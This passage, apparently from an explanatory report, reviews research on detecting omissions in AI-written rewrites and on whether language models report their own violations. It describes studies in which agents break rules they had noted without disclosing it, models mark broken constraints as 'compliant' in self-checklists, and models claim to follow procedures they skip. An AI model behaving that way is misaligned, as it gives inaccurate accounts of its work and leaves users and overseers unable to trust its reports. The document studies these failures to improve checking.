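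The gap between omissions and additions is not always so wide. In a study of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits, also cited by Lin and colleagues, 47% of the summaries contained an omission and 42% an unsupported statement. The counts depend on what reviewers think a summary should contain, and a concise note can properly leave out much of a conversation. Additions can also be serious. In an audit by Fox's team, two of three commercial products produced notes describing a physical examination after telephone consultations, where none could have taken place.

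Fox and colleagues tested whether a judge model could catch such errors by comparing a note with the transcript of the consultation. Fox is affiliated with Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, and the team was already using one of the judges in its own production work. The team may therefore have a commercial interest in the results, though it released the benchmark, the prompts and all the judgments.

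The researchers audited 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. So rather than treat the notes as the correct answers for a test, they had models extract a list of facts from each transcript, audited the lists, and used them to repair the notes. They then made faulty copies of each repaired note, each with one planted error, which produced 500 pairs. In 298 pairs, the faulty copy lacked a fact from the repaired note, and in the other 202 it contained an addition or alteration.

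Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note. Of the attempts to delete every trace of a fact, 44% failed a later check. The final set includes some omissions where part of the fact remains and others where the full fact is restated elsewhere in the note.

### How eight judges performed

The team built eight judges by combining two options for each of three choices. Each judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether the note left out anything important. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The team either asked it once, or asked it eight times and combined the answers. All eight judges used the same GPT-family model, with no reasoning before the answer.

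The first measure was paired discrimination, which is how often the judge scores the faulty note below its clean twin:

discrimination = share of pairs in the right order + ½ × share of ties

Guessing would score 0.5. The main evaluation used 495 pairs, and the table shows four of the eight judges. "Support" means the judge checked only for unsupported content, and "completeness" means it also checked for missing content. In the last two columns, the judge saw a single note without the clean version for comparison.

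| Judge | Discrimination: additions and alterations | Discrimination: omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, yes/no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support, score, asked eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, asked eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

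Across all eight judges, discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Half of the judges had no instruction to look for missing content, so their low scores on omissions are unsurprising, but the four that had one still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

No judge was usable on single notes. The best discriminator flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The yes/no judge in the third row caught far more omissions, but a company using it would have to investigate about a third of its clean texts.

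The pattern also appeared when a Gemini model judged the notes with two of the same prompts. Its discrimination was 0.95 and 0.96 on additions and alterations, but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. It did better on single notes, catching about 20% of the omissions with a false alarm rate of at most 3.6%. But it could not run without reasoning, so the improvement may come from the reasoning, the model or both.

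### Remedies that failed

Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy. Three of them changed what the judge checked, how it answered and how often it answered, which are the choices behind the eight designs. Together, these three raised discrimination on omissions only from 0.500 to 0.634. They mostly changed how often the judge reported a problem, so detections and false alarms rose or fell together.

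The fourth remedy was to change the prompt's wording. The prompt for the judge from the team's production work included a line saying that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6% with no increase in false alarms, though the judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes. For users, deleting a line that discourages reporting omissions is therefore no substitute for asking for them directly.

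Finally, the researchers used a program called GEPA to rewrite the prompts automatically, based on a judge's mistakes, and keep any new wording that scored better. The best new prompt for checking individual facts scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on discrimination for the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on notes withheld from the program. Someone who tunes a checking prompt on a few examples can easily mistake a similar gain for a real improvement.

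One of GEPA's prompts used a better method, telling the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. It failed at first because the judge had no room to carry out these steps. Running the same prompt with a large reasoning allowance raised the judge's discrimination on omissions from 0.546 to 0.669.

### Turning absence into presence checks

A presence check is a closed question about whether a text contains one fact, such as "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" It gives a judge something specific to search for, unlike "Is anything missing?" Fox and colleagues used presence checks in two ways.

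The first method is a pipeline of separate steps. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A model then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the program flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The pipeline caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones.

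The other method is the GEPA prompt with its reasoning allowance, which does the listing and checking in a single call. The researchers ran it three times and flagged a note if at least two runs scored it below 10. It caught 36.9% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes. It costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 for the pipeline, but it returns only a score, while the pipeline names the missing fact.

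A further experiment separated the effect of the list from that of the closed questions. An ordinary judge had a discrimination of 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the pipeline's list of facts, but still asking for one overall score, raised this to 0.634. Asking a separate present-or-absent question about each fact on a similar list gave 0.786. Most of the gain came from the individual answers, so adding a list of requirements to a prompt and asking for one grade helps much less than asking about each requirement separately.

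Averaging the answers also makes omissions hard to detect, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the total. Clean notes covered an average of 95.3% of their listed facts, and notes with omissions covered 92.9%. On a subset of the notes, flagging any note that missed a critical fact caught 2.7 times as many omissions as flagging notes whose average fell below a threshold, with the same answers and the same rate of false alarms.

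Presence checks are poor at detecting additions because an invented sentence removes nothing from the note. The pipeline's coverage score had a discrimination of only 0.66 on added or altered content, well below the ordinary judges, while the single GEPA prompt scored 0.98. A user who adopts presence checks still needs to check that the source supports what the rewrite says.

### Objections and limits

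The pipeline and the procedure that produced the benchmark both begin by listing the facts in a transcript, so the pipeline's advantage could come partly from counting the same things as facts. However, a simpler fact-by-fact method with its own prompts did about as well at telling faulty notes from clean ones. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict was which, and sided with the pipeline every time. This evidence is weaker because the physician was one of the paper's authors.

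Both methods missed nearly all deletions of facts that were also stated elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. The information was still in these notes, but usually under a different heading, where a reader might not look. A long report can have the same fault if a rewrite drops a condition from the recommendations and leaves it only in an appendix. A presence check should therefore specify the section where the fact has to appear.

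The rates also changed when the researchers applied the methods to 261 notes from commercial products. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those that reviewers had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes are less complete than the repaired ones, so a strict checker flags more of them, and some of the "false" alarms may have been omissions that reviewers missed. With a stricter threshold chosen on these notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the cleared ones. Users of such a check should therefore set its threshold on their own texts.

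### What remains after checking 1,000 rewrites

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 rewrites contain an omission, the other 800 are faultless, and the detection rates from the clinical benchmark hold. The pipeline would flag about 49 of the faulty texts (24.6% of 200) and 22 of the faultless ones (2.7% of 800). Of the 929 texts it did not flag, 151, or about 16%, would be faulty.

In general, if q is the share of texts with an omission, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of unflagged texts that are still faulty is:

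q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

The table compares the two methods with the yes/no judge that looked for missing content and answered eight times.

| Check | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct | Unflagged texts still faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | n/a | 20.0% |
| Yes/no judge, asked eight times | 85 | 257 | 25% | 17.5% |
| Pipeline of presence checks | 49 | 22 | 69% | 16.2% |
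| Single prompt with reasoning | 74 | 50 | 60% | 14.4% |

The yes/no judge finds more omissions than either the pipeline or the single prompt, but the texts it passes are more likely to be faulty because it flags so many good texts that faulty ones make up a larger share of the rest. The single prompt finds about 25 more faulty texts than the pipeline but produces about 53 more flags to investigate. With any of the three, a text that passes is only slightly less likely to be faulty than an unchecked one.

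These figures are rough because the pipeline's false alarm rate is based on only three flags among 112 clean notes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 7.6%, which would mean between 7 and 61 false flags. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many rewrites are faulty. If only 50 of the 1,000 rewrites had an omission, the pipeline would produce about 12 correct flags and 26 false ones.

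A company that has already listed the facts a rewrite must keep should do better than this, though Fox and colleagues did not test that case. Much of the difficulty in their experiment was deciding which facts a note needed. When they also flagged notes for missing moderately important facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but false alarms rose to 35.7% because good notes often leave such facts out. The recall notice, by contrast, has eight agreed items, and a notice that lacks any of them is faulty.

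### Learning what matters from past summaries

When nobody has listed what a text should include, a checker can try to learn it from people's past choices. OmitEHR does this for the hospital-course section of a discharge summary, which describes what happened during a patient's stay. Lin and colleagues collected 5,000 admissions with summaries written by clinicians. A language model labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the underlying records according to whether the clinician's summary stated it directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict, from the record alone, which sentences a clinician would use.

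To check a new AI-written summary, OmitEHR ranks the sentences in the record by predicted importance and keeps the top 100. A judge model decides whether the summary covers each one, and the system reports those that it does not:

candidate omissions = top 100 sentences ∩ sentences that the summary does not cover

Because the judge examines at most 100 sentences, the cost does not grow with the length of the record. Checking one summary took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

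Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries, along with candidates from a rival system that used a language model to rate each sentence's importance. The clinicians didn't know which system had produced which candidates. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of OmitEHR's candidates as meaningful omissions, compared with 33.2% of the rival's. Both clinicians confirmed 28.4% of OmitEHR's and 6.8% of the rival's. The difference between the "at least one" and "both" figures shows how much experts disagree about what a summary needs, even when they are judging a specific sentence.

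The review measured how many of the reported omissions were real, but not how many real omissions the system found. The system probably misses many. On average, the top 100 sentences contained only about half of those labelled as important, partly because long records have more than 100 important sentences. The method also learns from what people wrote, so if clinicians habitually leave out something important, the model will learn that it can be omitted.

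An organisation with thousands of old reports and human-written plain-language versions of them could try the same approach. For a single recall notice, a person can write the list in minutes. A learned ranking would be most useful for suggesting sentences that person may have overlooked.

### Changing the source to test for an omission

COVERAGE-TRACE tests whether a rewrite depends on a fact chosen in advance. A language model can assign a probability to any text, given what comes before it. Changing the fact in the source should make a summary less probable if the summary mentions that fact, and should make little difference if it doesn't.

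In the recall notice, the checker could replace "but only if opened" in the source with "even if unopened". A rewrite that limits the risk to opened cartons now contradicts its source and should become less probable. A rewrite that never mentions opening should be less affected. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, calculate the average log-probability of the summary's T tokens, where X is the source, S the summary and s_t its token at position t:

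ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ_t log p(s_t | X, earlier tokens of S)

They then subtract the value for the altered source, X′:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A small Δ suggests that the summary omits the fact. The result can depend on the replacement, so the researchers averaged over up to three replacements.

COVERAGE-TRACE, a method for detecting omissions, was tested on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary stated a fact and the other left it out or made it vaguer, for example by changing "nearly three quarters" of schools to "a large share". With four small open models, COVERAGE-TRACE achieved an AUROC between 0.764 and 0.825. AUROC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen summary with an omission as more suspicious than a randomly chosen complete one, and 0.5 is chance. The best method that only compared the texts scored 0.640, but several of the competing methods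 were simplified versions of published systems.

The signal depends on the chosen fact. When the researchers assigned the replacements to the wrong examples, AUROC fell almost to chance, at 0.533–0.553. But the signal depends partly on the fact's wording. Replacing "simple" in one source with "straightforward", which means the same, reversed the ranking of the two summaries. After the researchers subtracted the effect of such rewording, AUROC for a single replacement dropped from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624.

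That is a serious weakness for checking rewrites, which are supposed to change the wording. The method also needs access to a model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in the required form. Karkehabadi and colleagues have shown that altering the source can reveal something about an omission, but for now, asking directly about the fact is more practical.

### A checking order for the recall notice

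The company should begin with the program checks on its requirement list, because they take almost no effort and nobody needs to read a draft closely until it passes them. Of these checks, the faulty notice fails only the search for "may", "might" or "could" near the word "illness".

Presence checks come next. Each item on the list becomes one question, and the answer has to quote the words that support it.

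| Required item | Question | Answer for the faulty notice |
|---|---|---|
| Lot 4471 | Does the notice identify lot 4471 as affected? | Yes: "from lots 4471 and 4482" |
| Condition | Does the notice limit the risk of illness to opened cartons? | No |
| Uncertainty | Does the notice present the illness as possible, not certain? | No: "will cause" |
| Warning | Does the notice tell people not to taste the drink? | Yes: "Do not taste it" |
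| Deadline | Does the notice give 30 June 2026 as the last day for refunds? | Yes: "by 30 June 2026" |

A person can answer the questions for one notice in a few minutes. If a judge model answers them, it should handle each question separately, and a program should confirm that every quotation appears in the notice. The quotation makes a wrong "yes" easier to spot because a reader can quickly see whether the quoted words support the answer.

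The checker then goes through the rewrite sentence by sentence, looking for the source passage that supports each claim. No passage supports "Consult your doctor." The presence checks come before this step only because omissions are easier to overlook, and a draft must pass both. A final reading of the whole notice can catch problems that separate questions miss, such as two sentences that contradict each other.

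If the company plans to use a judge model on many notices, it should first try the questions on texts whose faults it knows. The corrected 73-word notice can be the clean version, and deleting one required item at a time produces eight faulty ones. The judge should pass the clean version and fail each faulty one on the question about the deleted item. Nine texts are too few to estimate an error rate, but they can show whether the judge passes or rejects everything. With real notices, a "no" to any question should fail the draft.

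## Whether a model can report its own violations

Checking a rewrite takes work, so a user may instead ask the model whether it met every requirement. Accepting the answer is safe only if the model can reliably report its own violations. Researchers have measured the warnings that models give unprompted, their answers to direct questions and their internal signals of failure, mostly in tasks other than rewriting.

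### Warnings that models volunteer

Models sometimes disclose a failure unprompted. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) tested seven models released in 2024 on a large set of requests, each with several conditions. One request was for three Spanish explorers who had sailed around the world. GPT-4o's list included Ferdinand Magellan, with a note that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. The paper uses the term "intent hallucination" for this kind of failure, in which the answer may be factually accurate but drops or misreads part of the request.

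Hao and colleagues write that models often seemed to know they were omitting something. They acknowledged that an answer might not fully fit the question, then gave it anyway, usually when the wrong answer was a famous one. The researchers base this on reading the responses and give no count, so it does not show how often a user would receive such a note. They suspect that the notes come from training that encourages models to explain their reasoning. If so, the remark about Magellan may be part of an explanation that GPT-4o would have written anyway, not the result of checking the conditions.

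Hao and colleagues asked the same models to compare or summarise three articles but supplied only two, so the right response was to point out that one was missing. Depending on the model and the task, only 4% to 22% of responses were free of faults. Some models invented the missing article and treated it as real, while others said it was hypothetical before continuing. A user who asks for a rewrite of three sections but forgets to attach one runs a similar risk.

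A later study, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), found that agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, often did not disclose in their final reports that they had broken a rule. It put 12 open models in simulated workplaces where they could finish a task only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still lacked a required signature. When the rule was in an internal document and the software pressed the agent to finish, the models broke it in 43.6% of runs. In 98.3% of those violations, the model had received the text of the rule before it first used a work tool. A judge model read 98 of the violations and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before acting.

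When the user stated the same rule in the instruction, the violation rate was 8.5%. This is a reason to put the requirements for a rewrite in the request and not in an attached style guide, though the tasks in the experiment were impossible to complete within the rules. Rates also varied by model. With the rule in a document and pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Instead of silently breaking the rules, some models openly refuse a writing task as impossible, which GPT-5.2 did in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*.

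### Repeating the rules while breaking them

A user might ask the model to repeat the requirements to check that it understood them. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), a revised version of *Models Recall What They Violate*, tests whether a model that restates its constraints accurately also follows them. Its benchmark, DriftBench, has 38 research briefs from 24 scientific fields. Each brief sets five to eight hard constraints, such as a resource limit, and three to five banned moves, which are approaches the proposal may not take.

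Seven models wrote proposals from these briefs under four conditions. In one, the model wrote the proposal in a single turn. In another, the conversation ran for six turns and the user kept saying "Continue." The pressure condition also had six turns, but the user asked for improvements, such as "Make it more novel" or "Add one more component." The last condition was the pressure condition with two pauses for structured reflection. The user never told the model to abandon the brief.

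After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to restate the objective, the hard constraints and the banned moves word for word. The answer never entered the main conversation, so it could not act as a reminder. The brief remained in the model's input, so the question tested whether the model could find and repeat the constraints, not whether it had memorised them.

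A judge model then scored the final proposal's adherence to the hard constraints from 0 to 4, where 4 means that it respected all of them. The "knows-but-violates" (KBV) rate is the share of pressure runs in which the model restated the brief with at least 80% accuracy but scored below 4 for adherence:

KBV = (1/N) Σ_i [recall_i ≥ 0.8 and adherence_i < 4]

N is the number of runs, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Kruthof calculated the rate twice, once with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and once with GPT-5.4. The table's last column gives the average share of a brief's hard constraints that the proposal did not fully meet.

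| Model | KBV, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | KBV, GPT-5.4 as judge | Constraints not fully met, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

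The KBV rate runs from 7.9% to 93.4% under one judge and from 42.1% to 98.7% under the other. Across all models, the 1,423 final restatements of the brief that fitted within the output limit all passed the 80% threshold, so in practice the rate measures how often a proposal departed from at least one constraint. Forgetting cannot explain those departures, and a user can learn almost nothing about the draft from an accurate restatement.

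Llama 3.3 70B broke at least one constraint in nearly every run, but the last column shows that it still met about 85% of the constraints. Tests of whether models met all constraints at once showed the same pattern.

Kruthof had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore two models turn by turn. Under pressure, the share of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals with a departure rose from 42.1% after the first turn to 78.9% after the second and 86.8% by the fifth, so most of the increase came with the first request for an improvement. Pauses for reflection, which bring the brief back into view, helped some models and not others. They lowered Qwen3 235B's KBV rate from 55.4% to 36.0%, but left Llama 3.3 70B at 92.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 25.0%.

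### How serious the departures were

Most of the departures were small. Under Claude Opus 4.6, 91.1% of the runs that counted towards the KBV rate scored 3, meaning the proposal stretched a constraint without plainly breaking it. In the recall notice, changing "only if opened" to "especially once opened" would be a stretch of this kind and deleting the phrase would be a plain violation, but someone responsible for the notice would reject both.

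The cut-off between 3 and 4 also explains why the two judges produced such different rates. Under pressure, 84.5% of scores were a 3 or a 4, so a slightly stricter judge would score many more proposals below the cut-off. GPT-5.4 scored the same runs 0.535 points lower on average than Claude Opus 4.6. The judges agreed much more closely on the effect of pressure. Average adherence fell by about a third of a point with both judges, from 3.77 for single-turn proposals to 3.45 under pressure with Claude Opus 4.6, and from 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4.

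Human raters found more violations than the judge model did. Four volunteers, including Kruthof, rated a sample of proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them. Of the 486 constraints that both the volunteers and the judge model assessed, the volunteers marked 61 as stretched or violated, and the model marked 26. The volunteers marked 27 as plainly violated, and the model marked none. The volunteers found at least one violation in 7.7% of the single-turn proposals they rated and in 36.6% of those written under pressure. The 36.6% figure is probably the best single estimate of how often pressure led to a serious departure, though it rests on 109 proposals in total.

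A research proposal differs from a rewrite because the model has to invent most of the content, and the request "Add one more component" directly conflicts with a limit on resources. Repeatedly asking for a livelier version of a recall notice creates similar pressure, but DriftBench does not measure how that would affect the notice.

### What the models' own checklists showed

DriftBench also tests self-reports directly by instructing each model to end with a checklist of the constraints. For the five commercial models, Kruthof compared these checklists with a judge model's verdict on every hard constraint in the pressure and reflection conditions. The judge found 282 departures in 4,658 checks.

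Of those 282 broken constraints, 229 appeared in the model's own checklist. The models marked 223 of these as compliant. They flagged none of the 229 as broken, and none of the 4,052 satisfied constraints. The detection rate and false alarm rate, which are also used to assess judge models, were therefore both zero, so the checklists could not separate satisfied constraints from broken ones.

Kruthof's use of "silent" is narrower than the definition of a silent violation. He applies it only to departures from constraints that the model's final message does not acknowledge at all. He counts only 23 of these, and in 22 the output limit had cut the final message short. But a false "compliant" beside a constraint does not disclose the violation to the user either, so these cases are also silent violations, of the more harmful kind in which the model claims success. The 223 false "compliant" marks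 include some that the model hedged, and a hedge on a specific constraint could count as a weak announcement. The model openly renegotiated the constraint in only two of the 282 cases.

Most departures were stretches, so some of the disputed marks may reflect reasonable disagreement between the model and the judge over whether a constraint was satisfied or stretched. Such disagreement does not easily explain the total absence of flags, because human raters were stricter than the judge.

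### Confidence in a step or an answer

A model that never admits a failure outright could still express degrees of doubt, but early results for instruction-following were poor. In *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), small models rated their own confidence on a standard set of checkable instructions. Their ratings separated success from failure barely better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53.

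*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) found much the same in mathematics with four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models stated a percentage confidence after each step of a solution, and Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step. At that step, the average stated confidence was still between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors.

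Theron then replaced the confidence written at the wrong step with 10% and let the model continue. The models reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when he wrote 95%. So they could sometimes repair an error once doubt was inserted, but did not produce the doubt themselves. Inserting 10% after a correct step lowered the rate of solved problems by up to 22.8 points. These are small models doing arithmetic and algebra, and larger ones may monitor themselves better.

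Reports were more accurate when the model had to state a number it could calculate. *ConstraintBench* (2026) asks models to solve planning problems under constraints and to state the value of their solution, such as its total cost or profit, which a program then recalculates. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, misreported the value on 20 to 34 of 200 tasks, or 10% to 17%. In one case, GPT-5.2 Pro gave a correct solution but stated a value 2.3 times too high, so a false report does not always mean the solution is wrong.

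### Signals inside the model

Researchers can train probes on a model's internal activity to look for signs of failure that don't appear in its reply. In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) identified a direction in the model's representation of the prompt that predicts whether the response will comply, before the model starts writing it.

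Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used such probes as an early warning of format errors. They prompted a model to answer questions either in exactly three bullet points or in JSON, a structured data format, with specified fields. A probe read the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and predicted whether the answer would have the right format. It made a prediction only when its confidence reached a threshold q, which the researchers set as the lowest value that met this condition on a separate set of examples:

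(correct predictions with confidence ≥ q) / (all predictions with confidence ≥ q) ≥ 0.9

JSON errors were harder to predict than bullet-point errors. On two of three sets of questions, the probe made confident predictions for somewhat more than 8% of prompts, and on the third it made none. Those predictions were right at least 84% of the time. Ashok and May also found that probes did worse on longer outputs, which is a drawback for rewriting, and could not predict failures that the model lacked the knowledge to detect. A rewriting model does have the source in its prompt, but a probe that can predict the number of bullet points may not be able to predict whether the model will drop one condition from that source.

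A probe can also predict a model's failures well without detecting an internal representation of failure. If the model fails more often on difficult prompts, a probe can predict failures by recognising difficult prompts. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) makes this point about reasoning, where the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all help to predict whether the answer is right.

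Agarwal's recipe experiment shows that how good a probe looks depends on the baseline. His best probe for predicting omitted ingredients looks strong compared with always guessing the most common outcome, which is right 65.0% of the time. Its lead over guessing from each ingredient's own frequency was much smaller and came almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar.

Stronger evidence comes from changing a model's internal state and observing how its answer changes. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) argues that a model can represent that a constraint applies when the prompt only implies it, yet still answer as if it did not apply. To test this, the researchers copied internal states from a prompt that stated the constraint into a run where the model had to infer it, and checked whether the answer became correct. The paper also reports that models can favour the constrained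 answer even when the constraint is absent, so a correct answer alone does not show that the model used the constraint.

### Why a signal may never reach the reply

A probe succeeds because researchers train it on labelled examples of success and failure. The model produces its report through a different process, which may not use the same information. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites an experiment by Ferrara in which researchers altered a model's internal activity. Probes could recover information about the alteration even when the model's account was unreliable. According to *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), some internal components influence whether the model reports such an alteration. A model can therefore contain a signal while other components affect whether its reply mentions it.

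A report can also be accurate without depending on the signal. A model that always claims success will be right about every compliant draft without examining any of them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore requires more than accuracy to count a self-report as introspection. One other criterion is that the report depends on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. DriftBench's checklists were right about thousands of satisfied constraints, but they would fail an equivalent test because breaking a constraint did not lead the models to flag it.

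Asking a model about itself can also affect its answer. In *Don't Ask* (2026), models rated emotional states on a numerical scale while researchers read the corresponding internal activity. The ratings mostly reflected activity after the question and did not track activity before it. If the same applies to instructions, a model's answer to "Did you keep every condition?" may depend more on the question than on what happened while the model was writing. This is a guess, because the experiment did not involve instructions.

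A model's visible reasoning does not reliably show whether it followed a constraint. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) measures how closely reasoning text relates to each constraint, but cautions that this does not reveal whether the model used the constraint when it wrote the answer. A line such as "I must keep 'only if opened'" shows that the model noted the condition. The model could still violate it, as the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* broke rules they had written down.

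Training can improve self-reports, but the results are mixed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), which questions many claims about introspection, describes one careful experiment in which researchers trained two models on examples of accurate self-reports. In areas the training had not covered, the correlation between the models' reports and the weights that guided their choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. In a much smaller version, Agarwal mixed 20 questions and answers about the banned ingredients into the training data, and the model still could not list the ingredients.

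### Possible causes of a false report

The simplest explanation is that the model never made the comparison. It wrote "all eight items kept" without looking for the eight items. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gives a reason to expect this. Suppose that training rewards only the text y that a model produces, while the user also cares about b, what the model did to produce it. Two models can then write the same "I checked each item" and earn the same reward, although only one of them checked. Shin measures the resulting gap as the rate at which models promise to follow a procedure minus the rate at which they follow it:

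compliance gap = verbal compliance rate − actual compliance rate

In one paper's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions to read 50 files one at a time, then processed them as a batch every time. None of the six models tested read the files individually in that condition. But the paper gives the request as "check these files", which doesn't say to read them one at a time, so the missing instruction may partly explain the result. When the request said "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied in 90% to 100% of sessions. In another experiment, one correction was enough to produce compliance in all 30 sessions.

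The theoretical argument also proves less than the paper claims. It shows that this kind of training has no preference for models that really check, which is different from showing that models will skip the check. Shin's other theorem uses the data processing inequality from information theory. If f(y) is any analysis of the text, then:

I(b; f(y)) ≤ I(b; y)

Here, I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. No analysis can extract more information about the model's actions than the text contains, but the inequality does not determine how much that is. The text contained little in Shin's experiment, where nine people saw only the text. For each of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure, most of them failed to recognize that it had.

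In a rewriting task, the limit on self-reporting applies to claims about the process, such as "I compared every sentence with the source", but not to the condition missing from the rewrite, which anyone can find by comparing the two texts.

Another explanation is that the model did check its rewrite but made a mistake. It may have miscounted the words or accepted "especially once opened" as equivalent to "only if opened". *When Verification Fails* (2026) proposes that models test a claim against its most prominent constraint and accept the claim if that constraint holds. A model checking the recall notice this way might confirm the product and lot numbers and overlook the condition. The misreported values in *ConstraintBench* also look like calculation errors, since some came from converting units incorrectly.

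Finally, the model may be following a learned template when it reports. Completed checklists in its training data presumably mark items "done" far more often than "not done", and the model could reproduce that pattern whatever the draft contains. A learned template, or the absence of any check, fits the DriftBench results better than a faulty check does. A faulty check should sometimes reject satisfied constraints, but the models rejected none of the 4,052.

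Controlled changes to the recall notice could help separate the explanations. The tester first asks for a checklist on the corrected notice, then on a copy without "only if opened". If the model catches some planted faults and misses others, it is checking but making mistakes. If the checklist never changes, the tester can ask which requirements the notice breaks. A model that then lists failures in both versions is responding to the wording of the question, not to the notice. If the model finds the missing condition when it has to quote the words for each item, it was able to make the comparison but had not done so. Presenting the same draft as another writer's work would show whether the model judges its own work more leniently.

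### Getting more from a self-report

The practical remedy is to ask the model for a quotation as evidence that it met each requirement, instead of a verdict, as in the presence checks for the recall notice. *Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained* (2026) scores responses with a checker of this type, which identifies the sentences that support each constraint it considers satisfied, but this does not prove that quotations catch more faults. The clinical-note experiments by Fox and colleagues support asking about each fact separately, but they do not isolate the effect of a quotation.

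A person also needs to check the quotations against the requirement, because models readily supply justifications. When Shin asked models to record a reason for each decision, they did so in 97% of sessions, far more often than they followed most of the other procedures he tested. For example, "The drink will cause stomach illness" is a real quotation from the faulty notice, but it does not limit the risk to opened cartons.

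Running the check in a fresh session removes the earlier conversation, including any claim of success the model has made. In DriftBench, a judge that saw only the brief and the final proposal agreed closely with one that saw the whole conversation (κ between 0.73 and 0.89). This is indirect evidence that a checker loses little by not seeing how the draft was produced. However, DriftBench did not test whether a model is more honest about its own draft in a new session.

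The information and the question given to the fresh session matter more. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested models as checkers of 46 false answers that other models had written after reading misleadingly worded tool output. The checkers rejected every false answer only when they were given the missing facts and asked whether the answer was correct rather than whether the tool output supported it. Adding only the facts helped partly, and changing only the question did not help. To check a rewrite, the fresh session needs the full source, the requirement list and the draft. Even then, judge models tend to overlook omissions, so one general question about correctness is not enough.

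A report of full compliance should not shorten the user's own check. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" changes the odds that the rewrite broke a requirement as follows:

odds after "yes" = odds before × P("yes" | broken) / P("yes" | kept)

If a model says "yes" equally often in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the answer carries no information. DriftBench's checklists came close to that. An admission of failure is more useful because it shows the user where to look. In OpenAI's confession experiments, the model admitted its false word counts when the researchers asked for a separate report. But the user should confirm the fault before asking for a correction, since Theron's models often spoiled correct work when the text cast doubt on it.

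## What a silent violation costs compared with an announced failure

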